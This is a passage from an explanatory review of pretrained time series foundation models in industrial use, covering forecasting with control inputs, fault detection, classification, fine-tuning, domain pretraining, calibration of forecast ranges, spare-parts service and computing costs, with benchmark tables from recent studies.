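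When the control did have an effect and Bai also supplied the third factor's future values, regression removed the bias completely, while Chronos-2 kept 58% of the bias it had with only the factor's past values. Bai then used a real wind tunnel with randomly varied fan settings, where the true effect is known. The foundation models predicted only 20% to 50% of the intake fan's effect on air pressure. Such a model may forecast well while operators choose settings as they usually do, but a plant shouldn't use it to pick new settings without an experiment.

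### Which data suit a pretrained model

A strong, stable cycle is the most promising sign that a machine or process can be forecast well. Qiao and colleagues found in *It's TIME* that the leading models' gains are largest on regular seasonal series, and that all models score more alike on irregular ones. Their training data probably contributes to this. By a rough count in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), almost half the datasets used to train the two models it examined follow daily, weekly or similar cycles. Inputs that take effect immediately and stay within their usual range, such as opening hours, are also a good sign.

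Forecasts are more likely to fail when controls explain the target better than its own past does, when the controls' effect is delayed or builds up slowly, or when the plan includes new settings. They are also more likely to fail when operators adjust the controls in response to the same conditions that move the target.

A firm can find out which kind of data it has by comparing the errors of a simple average, a pretrained model given only the history, and a small regression given only the planned controls. On the milling machine, zero-shot Chronos-2 given only the history did slightly worse than the simple average, while CatBoost given only the controls had 40% less error than the simple average, so the controls clearly mattered more than the history.

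If the firm then gives a pretrained model the controls, its engineers can use Won's shuffling test to check whether the model uses them. They replace the true future inputs with those from another period and rerun the forecast. On the Wiener–Hammerstein circuit, this raised Chronos-2's error by 0.68 and left TimesFM-2.5's unchanged, so TimesFM-2.5 was not using the input. Chronos-2 passes the test even though it underestimates the inputs' effects, so a firm that needs the size of a response still has to change a setting on the machine and measure the result.

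## Fault detection and other jobs besides forecasting

A maintenance engineer wants to know whether a motor is failing and, if so, which part to replace, and often has little use for a forecast of the motor's current. BERT handled similarly varied jobs with nearly the same network, and members of the workshop panel wanted time series models to do more than forecast too. Two such jobs matter a great deal in industry. Anomaly detection finds readings that don't fit a machine's normal behavior, and classification sorts series into labeled kinds, such as "worn bearing" and "loose belt".

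### How a pretrained model can find faults

The simplest way to detect faults is to forecast each reading and raise an alarm when the error is large. In the town grid example, the network forecast 26 megawatts for the first reading of day 4, so a reading of 40 would raise an alarm but 27 would not. This method can miss slow faults, because once a drifting sensor's readings enter the history, the next forecast follows the drift.

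A model that learned to fill gaps, such as MOMENT, can instead try to reproduce the readings it receives. Goswami and colleagues use the squared difference between the real series and MOMENT's version as the anomaly score, assuming that the model reproduces familiar patterns well and strange ones badly. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can fail. The detector can miss a smooth fault because the model reproduces it easily, and it can raise a false alarm when a healthy pattern is too complicated to reproduce well.

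Engineers can also use the model's embeddings, the network's internal numbers for a series, instead of its output. They run windows of data from a healthy machine through the network, store the embeddings and flag any new window whose embedding lies far from the stored ones.

Classification usually relies on embeddings too. According to *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026), the standard procedure is to freeze the network's weights and train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on the embeddings of labeled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot, although it needs labels from the target task.

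In 2024 MOMENT performed respectably at both classification and anomaly detection. Across 91 classification datasets, its frozen embeddings averaged 79.4% accuracy. The best method trained on each dataset separately averaged 85.1%. MOMENT trailed even though its pretraining had included the training portions of the same archive. On 44 series with known anomalies, MOMENT scored 0.585 without further training, and a simple nearest-neighbor method scored 0.554. The nearest-neighbor method was slightly ahead on a different measure.

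That first measure is also generous, because it counts a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any moment of it. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) lists this practice and badly labeled datasets among the causes of inflated scores in anomaly detection. It reports that large networks showed no significant advantage over simpler methods in stricter tests.

### Jet engines, pumps and buildings

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) runs a stricter test of this kind on three types of industrial data. Its main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty example a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two worn engines score 5 and 3, and three healthy ones score 4, 2 and 1, the worn engine scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one worn and one healthy engine. The AUROC is therefore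 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The jet engine data come from a NASA simulator that ran 100 engines until they failed, recording 21 sensors. Wen and Chen cut the records into windows of 30 operating cycles and labeled a window "high risk" if it ended within 30 cycles of the engine's failure. They fitted each detector on 512 healthy windows and tested it on different engines. For the pumps, they fitted detectors on 160 recordings of normal sound and tested them on 320 recordings, half of them abnormal. For the buildings, they forecast the hourly readings of 12 electricity meters one hour ahead and inserted artificial faults into about 1% of them.

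The table gives the AUROC and the results at a fixed alarm threshold, set so that 5% of the training data would have triggered the alarm.

| Data | Detector | AUROC | Faults caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | Small trained network | 0.957 | 82% | 78% |
| Jet engines | Isolation Forest | 0.952 | 81% | 77% |
| Jet engines | MOMENT | 0.731 | 8% | 26% |
| Pump sounds | One-class support vector machine | 0.694 | 59% | 63% |
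| Pump sounds | MOMENT | 0.550 | 13% | 75% |
| Building energy | TimesFM-2.5 | 0.724 | 63% | 4% |
| Building energy | Chronos, smallest version | 0.722 | 64% | 4% |
| Building energy | LightGBM (trees) | 0.704 | 36% | 7% |
| Building energy | Ridge regression | 0.685 | 30% | 7% |

On the engines, MOMENT was nearly useless as an alarm. It flagged 8% of the high-risk windows and about 5% of the healthy ones (the second figure is calculated from the table). Isolation Forest, a classical method that looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, did almost as well as the small network. Its AUROC fell from 0.952 to about 0.64 when it was run on MOMENT's embeddings instead of the raw readings, so the embeddings had lost much of the useful information.

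The likely cause is scaling. Engine wear shows up largely as a slow shift in the level of the sensor readings, and MOMENT removes that shift when it rescales each window. Goswami and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't tell apart two series that differ only by a vertical shift. The small network received readings scaled once, against healthy engines, so the shift remained. The windows were also very short for MOMENT, which takes 512 values as input.

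The one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, clearly beat MOMENT on the pumps. But its AUROC of 0.694 is poor both for factory use and as a benchmark score, so the result is not a success for simple methods.

On the building data, TimesFM-2.5 had the highest AUROC and the lowest average forecast error (9.31, against 10.32 for Chronos). But better forecasts barely improved the alarms. TimesFM-2.5 raised about 23 false alarms for each correct one, and LightGBM scored slightly higher on a measure that rewards precise alarms (0.164 to 0.158). The test also makes every forecaster look better than it would in real use, because Wen and Chen inserted the faults only into the readings under test and left the history clean. By the second hour of a real six-hour fault, the model's history would include faulty readings.

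Wen and Chen measured the running costs of MOMENT and the small network on the same graphics card:

| | Small network | MOMENT |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one window | 0.29 ms | 13.4 ms |
| Time for 16 windows together | 0.27 ms | 50.0 ms |
| Peak memory, 16 windows | 2.6 MB | 691 MB |
| Size of the stored weights | 13.8 KB | 138 MB |

These times exclude loading the model and preparing the data, and they varied because other people were using the machine. A 13-millisecond delay is irrelevant for an engine that produces one set of readings per cycle. The ten-thousandfold difference in size matters more, because the small network could fit on a cheap chip inside the pump and MOMENT couldn't.

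The study is a fair test of using an older model off the shelf, but weak evidence of what pretraining can do. Wen and Chen used the smallest version of MOMENT, a 2024 model, with its weights frozen. They turned the pump sounds into grids of loudness by frequency and time, which are unlike most of the series in MOMENT's training data. Only the pump labels record abnormal behavior directly. The engine labels are a countdown to failure, and the building faults are artificial. Wen and Chen say that fine-tuning, or a model made for anomaly detection, could change the results.

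### A model pretrained to find anomalies

Lan and colleagues built such a model, TimeRCD, and it is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of Wen and Chen. They trained it on synthetic series with labeled anomalies, so it outputs an anomaly score directly and doesn't depend on how well it can reproduce or forecast the data. The same shape is normal in some training series and anomalous in others, as a spike is among square waves, so the network has to compare each stretch with the rest of the series. It can take in 5,000 values of a series.

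Without any training on the target data, TimeRCD competed against eight methods fitted to each dataset. It ranked first in 35 of 64 comparisons, which covered 16 datasets and four measures. Wen and Chen's study gave no reason to expect such a strong result from a zero-shot model.

General forecasting models did much worse at the same job. On one large archive of single-variable series, TimeRCD scored 27.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines catching faults with avoiding false alarms. Chronos scored 6.6, MOMENT 6.2 and TimesFM 6.0. A crude detector that only tracks how much the series varies within a moving window scored 6.9, so pretraining gave the general models no advantage over it on this archive.

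TimeRCD's wins are mostly on single series, however, and machines usually have many sensors. On the five datasets with several related measurements, it came first in 5 of 20 comparisons. On SWaT, which records a water treatment testbed, it scored 18.5, against 47.4 for the best network fitted to that dataset. If a plant has months of multi-sensor records from normal operation, a detector fitted to them should still work better than TimeRCD.

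The fitted methods have also improved. Park and Kang's PaAno trains a small convolutional network on the target's normal data, stores embeddings of typical short stretches, and scores new data by its distance from the nearest stored embeddings. They report the best results so far on TSB-AD, a benchmark with corrected labels, for single and multiple sensors. Lan and colleagues didn't compare TimeRCD with PaAno, so it's unclear whether TimeRCD would keep its lead on single series.

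### Classifying series

Small specialized methods are more competitive in classification. In *Big Models, Small Gains*, Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) froze two forecasting models, Chronos-Bolt and the much smaller Reverso, and trained a linear classifier on their embeddings. They compared these with other methods, including MiniRocket and Quant, which need no pretraining. MiniRocket slides thousands of short, nearly fixed filters along a series and passes the results to the same linear classifier. Quant summarizes each stretch of a series by its quantiles.

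They used six large datasets and gave the methods 1%, 10% or all of the training labels. The best frozen model was reliably worse than the best rival in 15 of 17 settings and tied with it in the other two. On sensor data from cars, with 1% of the labels, the best frozen model classified 73.7% of the examples correctly, compared with 84.8% for Quant. The gap on this dataset was wider with 1% of the labels than with 10%, although pretraining should help most when labels are scarce.

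Jain and colleagues found that pretraining did help. On five of the six datasets, the pretrained versions of both models beat copies with random weights every time, by up to 23 percentage points. Restoring the size of the readings, which the models' scaling had removed, recovered another 6 to 9 points on a dataset of phone movements. This supports the scaling explanation for MOMENT's failure on jet engines. Fine-tuning Reverso didn't close the gap on any of the three datasets where they tried it.

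Chronos-Bolt might have done better if Jain and colleagues had not taken its embeddings from the last layer. In *MantisV2*, Feofanov, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that embeddings from the early layers of Chronos-2 and TiRex work better for classification, apparently because the last layers specialize in forecasting.

MantisV2 is the best evidence for pretrained classifiers. It has only 4.2 million parameters, and Feofanov and colleagues trained it entirely on synthetic series. The network learns to give similar embeddings to two slightly different crops of the same series, and dissimilar embeddings to different series. They used synthetic data because the first Mantis had been trained on parts of the archives they used to test it.

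With frozen weights, MantisV2 averaged 75.6% on a collection of human-movement datasets, compared with 69.9% for TiRex, 68.5% for Chronos-2 and 67.9% for MOMENT. On brain signals, its lead over Chronos-2 was only about one point. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) also reports that models pretrained for classification usually outperformed forecasting models on 30 other datasets.

But Feofanov and colleagues' comparisons leave out MiniRocket and its relatives, which are the methods to beat. Jain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by O'Rourke and others that compared the first version of Mantis and MOMENT with Rocket, MiniRocket's predecessor. Rocket's features beat both models' embeddings on 103 datasets when all three were used with the same classifier.

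### Questions about robot arms

Engineers often have questions that don't fit any of these jobs. *FactoryBench* (2026), from a group led by ETH Zurich and the company Forgis, contains about 70,000 questions on recordings of robot arms that pick up boxes, drive screws and insert pegs. Some ask for a future sensor value. Others ask which fault has occurred, what would have happened if the arm had hit something, or how to fix the problem.

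The researchers tested Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.5 alongside six language models. The forecasting models could attempt only 3 of the 21 question types, because they can't read a question or choose between written answers. On those three types, they scored between 47% and 56% after a correction for lucky guesses. The three types come from two levels of the benchmark, on which Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best language model on such questions, averaged 12% and 15%.

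The researchers warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the language models' averages include many question types that the forecasting models weren't tested on. Most of the forecasting questions also didn't state a tolerance for error, so the researchers had to set one. Still, a forecasting model with 200 million parameters evidently predicts the next second of a robot's motion fairly well, and it took only a fraction of a second to do so.

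The language models could attempt every task but did most of them badly. On a sample of 60 questions, a robotics expert with analysis software scored 96% and 98% on the first two levels, while the best language model scored 71% and 66%. The best score for diagnosing and fixing problems was 21.5%. Newer language models may do better.

The first attempt to combine the two kinds of model didn't work. The researchers gave a language model a forecaster and other tools, but handing over the forecasting lowered the language model's score on the "what would have happened" questions by 10.5 points. Most of the drop came from cases where it copied the forecast without checking it.

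### Does one model serve many tasks?

Time series foundation models have not yet had a breakthrough like BERT's in jobs besides forecasting. Engineers can adapt them to a new task about as easily as they could adapt BERT, but the adapted models mostly lose to specialized systems, whereas BERT beat them. The pretrained models that do compete, TimeRCD and MantisV2, each use training designed for a single task. Feofanov and colleagues still list a joint model for classification and forecasting as future work.

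A company that buys a forecasting model should therefore not count on it to detect faults too. If the company has records of healthy operation, Isolation Forest or a small trained network is a better place to start. TimeRCD is worth trying on a new machine with a single important sensor and no such records, since the other methods would have no data to learn from.

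## Adapting a pretrained model to an industrial domain

If a pretrained model forecasts a company's series poorly, the company can adapt it. Supplying a longer history takes the least effort, and pretraining a new network on data from the company's own field takes the most. More effort doesn't reliably improve the forecasts, and in several tests it made them worse.

### From a longer history to new weights

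A longer history changes only the model's input, but it can help a great deal if the original history was short. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) used the largest Chronos model to forecast the next day's return on US stocks. With 5 days of past returns, the model's squared error was 47% higher than from forecasting zero every day. With 512 days, it was only 1.4% higher. A longer history can also make forecasts worse if it includes readings from equipment that has since been replaced, such as a plant's old furnace.

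Engineers can also retrieve related examples from past data and add them to the model's input. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* covers such methods. They could help with an annual shutdown when the previous one is too old to appear in the model's usual input. *MEMTS* (2026) instead stores rare patterns in a small trained module, without changing the model's own weights.

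The next option is to train only the output layer, which turns the network's embeddings into a forecast. This layer has few weights, so training it needs little data, and it can correct forecasts that are consistently too low. But it can't recover information that earlier steps removed, such as the slow shift in jet engine readings that MOMENT's scaling discards.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes a small change to layers inside the network:

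new weights = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

W₀ is a table of pretrained weights, which stay fixed. Training adjusts only B and A, two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales their product. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights, while B and A with a rank of 2 hold 4,000 in total. B starts at zero, so the model's forecasts are unchanged when training begins.

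With so few adjustable numbers, the model is less likely to overfit, meaning to learn chance patterns in the training period that won't recur. It can still overfit, though, and such a small change may not be enough for it to learn a very unfamiliar pattern. A company can store a separate B and A for each plant and remove them to restore the original model.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the model can specialize more, but it needs more data and overfits more easily. It can also lose general skill, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the town's grid operator fine-tunes a model on two uneventful years. If a large factory then closes, the model may adjust to the sudden drop in demand more slowly than the original would have, because the original had trained on many series with sudden drops.

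Finally, a company or a whole industry can pretrain on its own data, starting from random weights or continuing from an existing model. Pretraining requires many series from varied machines and conditions, and the resulting model may forecast badly outside that domain.

### Fine-tuning on business processes

*Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compares zero-shot forecasting, LoRA and full fine-tuning on software logs of office and hospital work. The logs record each step of a case, such as the arrival of an invoice and then its payment. For every pair of steps, the researchers counted how often one directly followed the other each day, then forecast the counts for the next seven days.

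Twelve pretrained models forecast four public logs without fine-tuning. The logs have 21 to 149 series each and cover between ten months and two years. By average absolute error, the models beat both a seasonal naive forecast and a tuned XGBoost model in 44 of 48 comparisons. Two very small Chronos models and two older Moirai models failed to beat both, each only on loan applications.

The table shows average absolute errors for some of the models before and after fine-tuning.

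| Model | Fine-tuning | Loan applications | Purchase orders | Sepsis patients | Hospital billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | – | 8.30 | 14.47 | 0.117 | 1.77 |
| Moirai 2.0 | None | 6.87 | 10.99 | 0.084 | 1.39 |
| Chronos-2 | None | 7.25 | 11.39 | 0.090 | 1.39 |
| Chronos-2 | Full | 7.89 | 11.40 | 0.104 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-Bolt Small | None | 7.72 | 11.85 | 0.100 | 1.40 |
| Chronos-Bolt Small | Full | 8.58 | 11.60 | 0.087 | 1.38 |
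| Moirai 1.1, large | None | 9.29 | 12.30 | 0.086 | 1.43 |
| Moirai 1.1, large | LoRA | 8.27 | 12.27 | 0.090 | 1.47 |
| Moirai 1.1, large | Full | 9.25 | 23.06 | 0.114 | 1.43 |

LoRA cut the large Moirai 1.1 model's error on loan applications by 11%, which only brought it level with seasonal naive. On the two hospital logs, LoRA slightly increased the model's error. Full fine-tuning nearly doubled its error on purchase orders, probably because the model has 311 million weights and overfit the training data, which had only about 27,000 values (184 days of 149 series).

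Switching to a newer model helped more than fine-tuning an old one. Moirai 2.0 has only 11 million weights, but without fine-tuning it has the lowest error in the table on three of the four logs.

The test may understate what fine-tuning can do. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on 48-day stretches but tested with the whole available history, so the test inputs were much longer than any used in fine-tuning. They also tried only one LoRA setting, with a rank of 2. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the smaller Moirai 1.1's errors on any log, which suggests that the training barely changed its weights.

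On the sepsis log, the low errors are misleading. Yu and colleagues rebuilt process diagrams from the forecasts and checked what share of patients' actual paths fitted them. The share was 4% to 18% for Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5, compared with 39% for seasonal naive and 75% for XGBoost. Most pairs of steps in this log are rare, so a forecast of zero usually has a small error. But forecasting zero also removes the connection between the two steps from the diagram, which probably explains the poor fit.

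### Is full fine-tuning still necessary?

TSFMs do not always need full fine-tuning to compete in real-world use, contrary to the NeurIPS workshop's claim. On Yu and colleagues' logs, the zero-shot models were competitive, and full fine-tuning was the riskiest choice.

The claim fits other fields better. Fine-tuning on a year of Texas solar data more than halved TimesFM's error. Fine-tuning also gave smaller gains on the steel plant and the milling machine, but it made forecasts worse for the Fribourg school buildings, where the zero-shot models already beat every rival. So fine-tuning seems most worthwhile when the zero-shot model trails a simple method trained on the same data, because the gap shows that the data contain something the model hasn't learned.

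Research on fine-tuning is also divided. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning consistently improved on zero-shot forecasts across a varied set of datasets. *SWIFT* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Chronos-2 can make it worse on some datasets, and that poorly matched training data can do harm. Its proposed method fine-tunes the model separately for each forecast, using only the history available at that moment.

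BERT needed fine-tuning too. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning was unstable on some small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the model that scored best on validation data. But fine-tuning reliably put BERT ahead of the older systems, while a fine-tuned TSFM sometimes does worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

A company can take the same precaution as BERT's developers. It can set aside a few weeks of data from after the training period, test the original model and several fine-tuned versions on that data, and keep the original unless a fine-tuned version is clearly better.

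### Pretraining on stock returns

Rahimikia and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with pretraining from scratch. For each year from 2001 to 2023, they trained only on earlier data and forecast each US stock's return for the next day. They then simulated buying the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts each day and betting against the 10% with the lowest.

The table gives results with 512 days of history. An R² of zero means the model's squared error equals that of always forecasting zero, and a negative R² means the model's error is larger. The Sharpe ratio is the yearly return divided by its volatility, so higher is better.

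| Model | Training | R² | Yearly return before costs | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | US returns | −0.03% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos (710M) | Zero-shot | −1.37% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos (710M) | Fine-tuned on US returns | −1.89% | −0.9% | −0.32 |
| Chronos (46M) | Pretrained on US returns | −0.59% | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM 2 (500M) | Zero-shot | −2.80% | −1.5% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM 2 (500M) | Fine-tuned on US returns | −146.79% | −4.1% | −0.73 |
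| TimesFM (20M) | Pretrained on US returns | −14.75% | 30.1% | 3.61 |

After fine-tuning, the large Chronos model could no longer rank stocks. A Chronos model one-fifteenth the size, pretrained only on US returns, came fairly close to CatBoost's performance. The public models may also have had an unfair advantage, since their pretraining data could overlap with the test years.

This is still weak evidence against fine-tuning. Rahimikia and colleagues kept the settings that the models' developers recommended. Fine-tuned TimesFM's squared error was about 2.5 times that of always forecasting zero. A network can avoid such a result just by learning to output values near zero, so the training probably went wrong, and other settings might have worked much better.

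Adding stock returns from other countries and monthly figures on companies' finances to the small TimesFM's data raised its Sharpe ratio from 3.61 to 7.62, above CatBoost's. Replacing the company figures with an equal amount of synthetic data brought comparable gains, so the benefit seems to come from the amount and variety of the added data rather than its financial content.

The returns are useful for ranking the models, but they don't represent a workable investment, because they depend heavily on small stocks and leave out trading costs. At a trading cost of 0.4%, the highest tested, every strategy in the cost tables lost money. The foundation model experiments also took a lot of computing, about 50,000 GPU hours in total.

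### Finding enough industrial data

The US stock data contained 131 million daily values. A plant with forty sensors that record every second would collect that many in 38 days, so the number of readings is rarely the obstacle. But the plant's readings would be less varied, because they come from a few machines that do the same work every day and seldom fail, whereas the stock data came from about 54,000 securities. Datadog's own telemetry was varied enough to pretrain Toto, but few manufacturers have data that varied.

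*FactoryNet* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset intended to help fill this gap. It contains about 57,000 runs by six kinds of robot arm and a milling machine, with 113 million time steps, about 70% of them simulated. It sorts the signals into commands, effort (such as motor current), measured results and background conditions, so that data from different manufacturers fit one format.

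The experiments so far don't show that pretraining on this collection improves a foundation model. They used small classifiers, without pretraining, to test what carries over from simulated robots to real ones. A classifier trained on simulated runs recognized the stages of a pick-and-place job on two real robots with 76% and 67% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on data from those robots.

Detectors trained on the ordinary simulations found no usable sign of faults on either robot. Adjusting the simulator to match how one fault, an extra load, changes one robot's motor current improved detection of that fault. A detector trained on the new simulations reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, up from 0.61. But the adjustment required real recordings of the fault, which a plant often lacks, and it didn't work for the other robot.

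The type of signal also matters more than the number of signals. In another test, a small network was trained to predict a healthy robot's readings from its commands, and large errors were treated as signs of a fault. The AUROC was 0.95 when the network predicted measured torque, but only 0.61 when it predicted position and speed. A plant building its own training dataset should therefore record commands and torque or motor current, not just position and speed.

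### Simulating oil wells

Haugland and colleagues used simulation to pretrain forecasting models for oil wells. They chose two faults: severe slugging, in which liquid and gas surge through the pipe in turn, and a more general flow instability. Both make sensor readings rise and fall in slow waves.

They first compared real well data with series from SarSim0, a general simulator that combines trends, seasonal cycles and noise. The simulated series were far too jagged. The average correlation between a reading and the five before it was only 0.386, compared with 0.999 in the real data.

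To produce smoother waves, they simulated random networks of 15 to 50 masses joined by springs. They used series from SarSim0 as the forces on each network and the movements of a few masses as artificial sensor readings. This raised the correlation to 1.000 (rounded), but the new series had much stronger trends than the real ones.

The researchers then trained three copies of the same network from scratch, one on each mixture of simulated data. Each copy trained on about 205 million series, which took one to two days on a single GPU. The table gives MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The general tasks are the 54 GIFT-Eval tasks with only one series to forecast at a time.

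| Training data | Severe slugging | Flow instability | General tasks | General tasks where it beat seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General simulator | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.794 | 43 of 54 |
| Simulator with springs | 0.668 | 0.698 | 1.137 | 21 of 54 |
| Half of each | 0.639 | 0.677 | 0.826 | 42 of 54 |

Adding the springs lowered the error on severe slugging by 5% but raised the error on general tasks by 43%, which made the model worse than seasonal naive. The half-and-half mixture lowered the error on severe slugging by 9% and raised the general error by only 4%. As in the finance study, the model did better in the target domain when its training data also included other kinds of series.

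The loss of general skill is large enough to be convincing, but the gains on oil wells are less certain. Haugland and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences of 2% to 9% could be due to chance. They also chose the two faults and designed the springs after looking at the well data and early forecast scores, and kept no wells aside for a final test. An operator who tries this method should design the simulator on some wells and test the model on others.

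## Deciding on deployment: reliability of the stated uncertainty, cost and upkeep

A firm that has found an accurate model still has to decide whether to rely on it every day. The decision depends partly on whether the model's forecast ranges are right, because firms use them to set stock levels and alarm limits.

Suppose a depot uses four pumps a month on average. Its supplier takes six months to deliver and it reorders monthly, so its stock has to cover seven months. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, give the textbook rule for how many to hold:

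stock target = average monthly demand × months + z × monthly spread × √months

The spread is the standard deviation of monthly demand, and z is 1.28 for a 90% chance of meeting all demand. With a spread of 3, the target is 28 + 10 = 38 pumps. If the model understates the spread as 1.5, the target falls to 33 and the true chance of meeting all demand falls to 74%. The depot would then run short about one time in four instead of the planned one in ten.

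Alarms are even more sensitive to errors in the stated uncertainty. If a sensor sends a reading every minute and the alarm sounds outside the 99.8% range, engineers should expect about three false alarms a day. If the range actually contains only 98% of normal readings, they will get about 29 a day and will soon ignore them.

### How often outcomes fall outside the range

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that its 80% interval misses 20% of outcomes. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas checked this for six foundation models using coverage error, the difference between the actual miss rate and 20%.

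The worst results came from vehicle counts at a road junction in Iași, Romania, with one reading per second. TimesFM was almost perfectly calibrated ten seconds ahead, but at half an hour, the longest horizon, its coverage error was 0.73, meaning about 93% of the counts fell outside an interval meant to miss 20%. Moirai 2.0's interval missed about 76%. Chronos-2 and TiRex kept their coverage error below 0.06 at every horizon.

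However, the recording lasts only about two hours, and under the researchers' rules for splitting it, only two half-hour forecasts fit. The trained model, PatchTST, did about as badly as TimesFM, but this is weak evidence about trained networks. The researchers had shrunk PatchTST to one layer and one attention head to match the foundation models' speed, and it had very little data to train on.

They partly attribute Chronos-2's reliability to rounding values into tokens, but only the first Chronos did that. Ansari and colleagues replaced the rounding with direct quantile forecasts.

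A better explanation is how each model makes long forecasts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that all the models that built long forecasts in stages were overconfident. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt, for example, add their central forecast to the history and treat it as measured data. If the first stage ends at 26 megawatts, give or take 3, the next starts from exactly 26, without the 3-megawatt uncertainty. TiRex, which doesn't need stages, was better calibrated.

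TimesFM-3 now generates the whole forecast at once, which may have fixed the problem. But in Choi and colleagues' wind-power test, its 80% range still contained only 72% of outcomes, so a firm should check how often outcomes fall within the model's stated ranges.

Stated uncertainty is more reliable for short forecasts. Adler and colleagues compared the share of outcomes that should fall below each of nine predicted quantiles with the share that did. For five foundation models, the average gap was around 5 percentage points or less on five of six datasets. ARIMA and N-BEATS had larger gaps, mostly because their ranges were too wide.

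*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger test of 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, all with short horizons. The average gap was 5.0 points for TiRex, 6.4 for Chronos-2, 7.4 for TimesFM-2.5 and 14.7 for Sundial, whose 80% interval contained only 40% of outcomes. These figures understate the miscalibration, because an interval that is too wide at one step can cancel out one that is too narrow at another. The gaps were 40% larger on average when measured separately at each step.

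A good CRPS on a leaderboard is not enough to show that a model's stated uncertainty is reliable, because CRPS also rewards accurate central forecasts. On blood glucose data, Adler and colleagues found that a metric closely related to CRPS wrongly ranked ARIMA as the best calibrated model.

### Correcting the ranges

A firm can often repair poor ranges without retraining the model by relabelling its quantiles, which is called recalibration. Suppose the grid operator's records show that demand stayed below the model's 90% quantile only 80% of the time, but below its 97% quantile 90% of the time. The operator can then use the 97% quantile wherever it needs a 90% one.

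On daily traffic data from Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% interval contained 77% of outcomes, and a correction fitted to earlier forecasts raised that to 91%. Across all the models in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, the same method cut the overall calibration gap by 37%. But when the researchers measured each step separately, calibration improved in only 62% of the combinations of model and dataset. A firm should therefore test its correction on later data before using it.

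A single correction also can't fix errors that differ between forecasts. When the smallest Moirai predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Opposite errors at cleaner times hid this in the average, and recalibration left the pattern almost unchanged. Similarly, if forecast ranges are too wide for the next hour and too narrow for tomorrow, widening them all makes the next-hour ranges worse.

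With enough records, the operator could fit separate corrections for near and distant hours, or for busy and quiet periods. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* points out that zero-shot models have an advantage here, because the firm doesn't need its data for training and can use more of it for calibration. Any correction will go out of date when demand patterns change, so someone has to refit it.

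### When accurate forecasts leave orders unfilled

Even a correct spread doesn't help much if the central forecast is too low. Chin and colleagues tested 38 methods on a live spare-parts contract, where 70% of the monthly demand figures are zero. They replayed 20,330 real orders and counted an order as filled only if every item was in stock. All methods used the stock rule above with the same z.

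| Method | Accuracy rank | Orders filled | Stock held (naive = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt Small | 3 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive (repeats the last month) | 11 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Croston | 35 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 37 | 91% | 1.49 |

Croston and ADIDA, two classical methods for irregular demand, rank near the bottom for accuracy but near the top for service. When most months have no demand, a forecast close to zero has a small error but leaves the shelves nearly empty.

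The comparison is a little unfair, since Croston held almost four times as much stock as TimesFM. Across all 38 methods, the correlation between accuracy rank and service rank was −0.56. When Chin and colleagues gave each method its own most economical z, the correlation shrank to −0.28, which could be due to chance. But raising z didn't make up for the low forecasts. At the highest z they tried, TimesFM and the moving average filled only 57% to 63% of orders.

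Part of Chronos-2's trouble seems to come from scaling. The model subtracts the mean of the history, which the zeros pull down. When the group calculated the mean and standard deviation only from months with demand, the share of orders filled rose from 54% to 63%, although the forecast error rose by 14%. This took no training, but it only brought Chronos-2 level with repeating last month's demand. A depot should choose its model by replaying its own orders and comparing service and stock costs, because the MASE ranking could easily mislead it.

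### What the models cost to run

Computing is a small cost for most firms. Mistral timed a one-day forecast from three weeks of quarter-hourly history on eight threads of a standard server processor, and it took 140 milliseconds with the largest Timestral model and 10 with the smallest. Forecasting 10,000 sensors one after another would therefore take 23 minutes with the largest model and under two minutes with the smallest, which is fast enough for a daily plan. To update every minute, a plant would need a graphics processor or, with the smallest model, a second server. Amazon reports that Chronos-2 makes over 300 forecasts a second on one mid-range graphics processor, so all 10,000 would take about half a minute.

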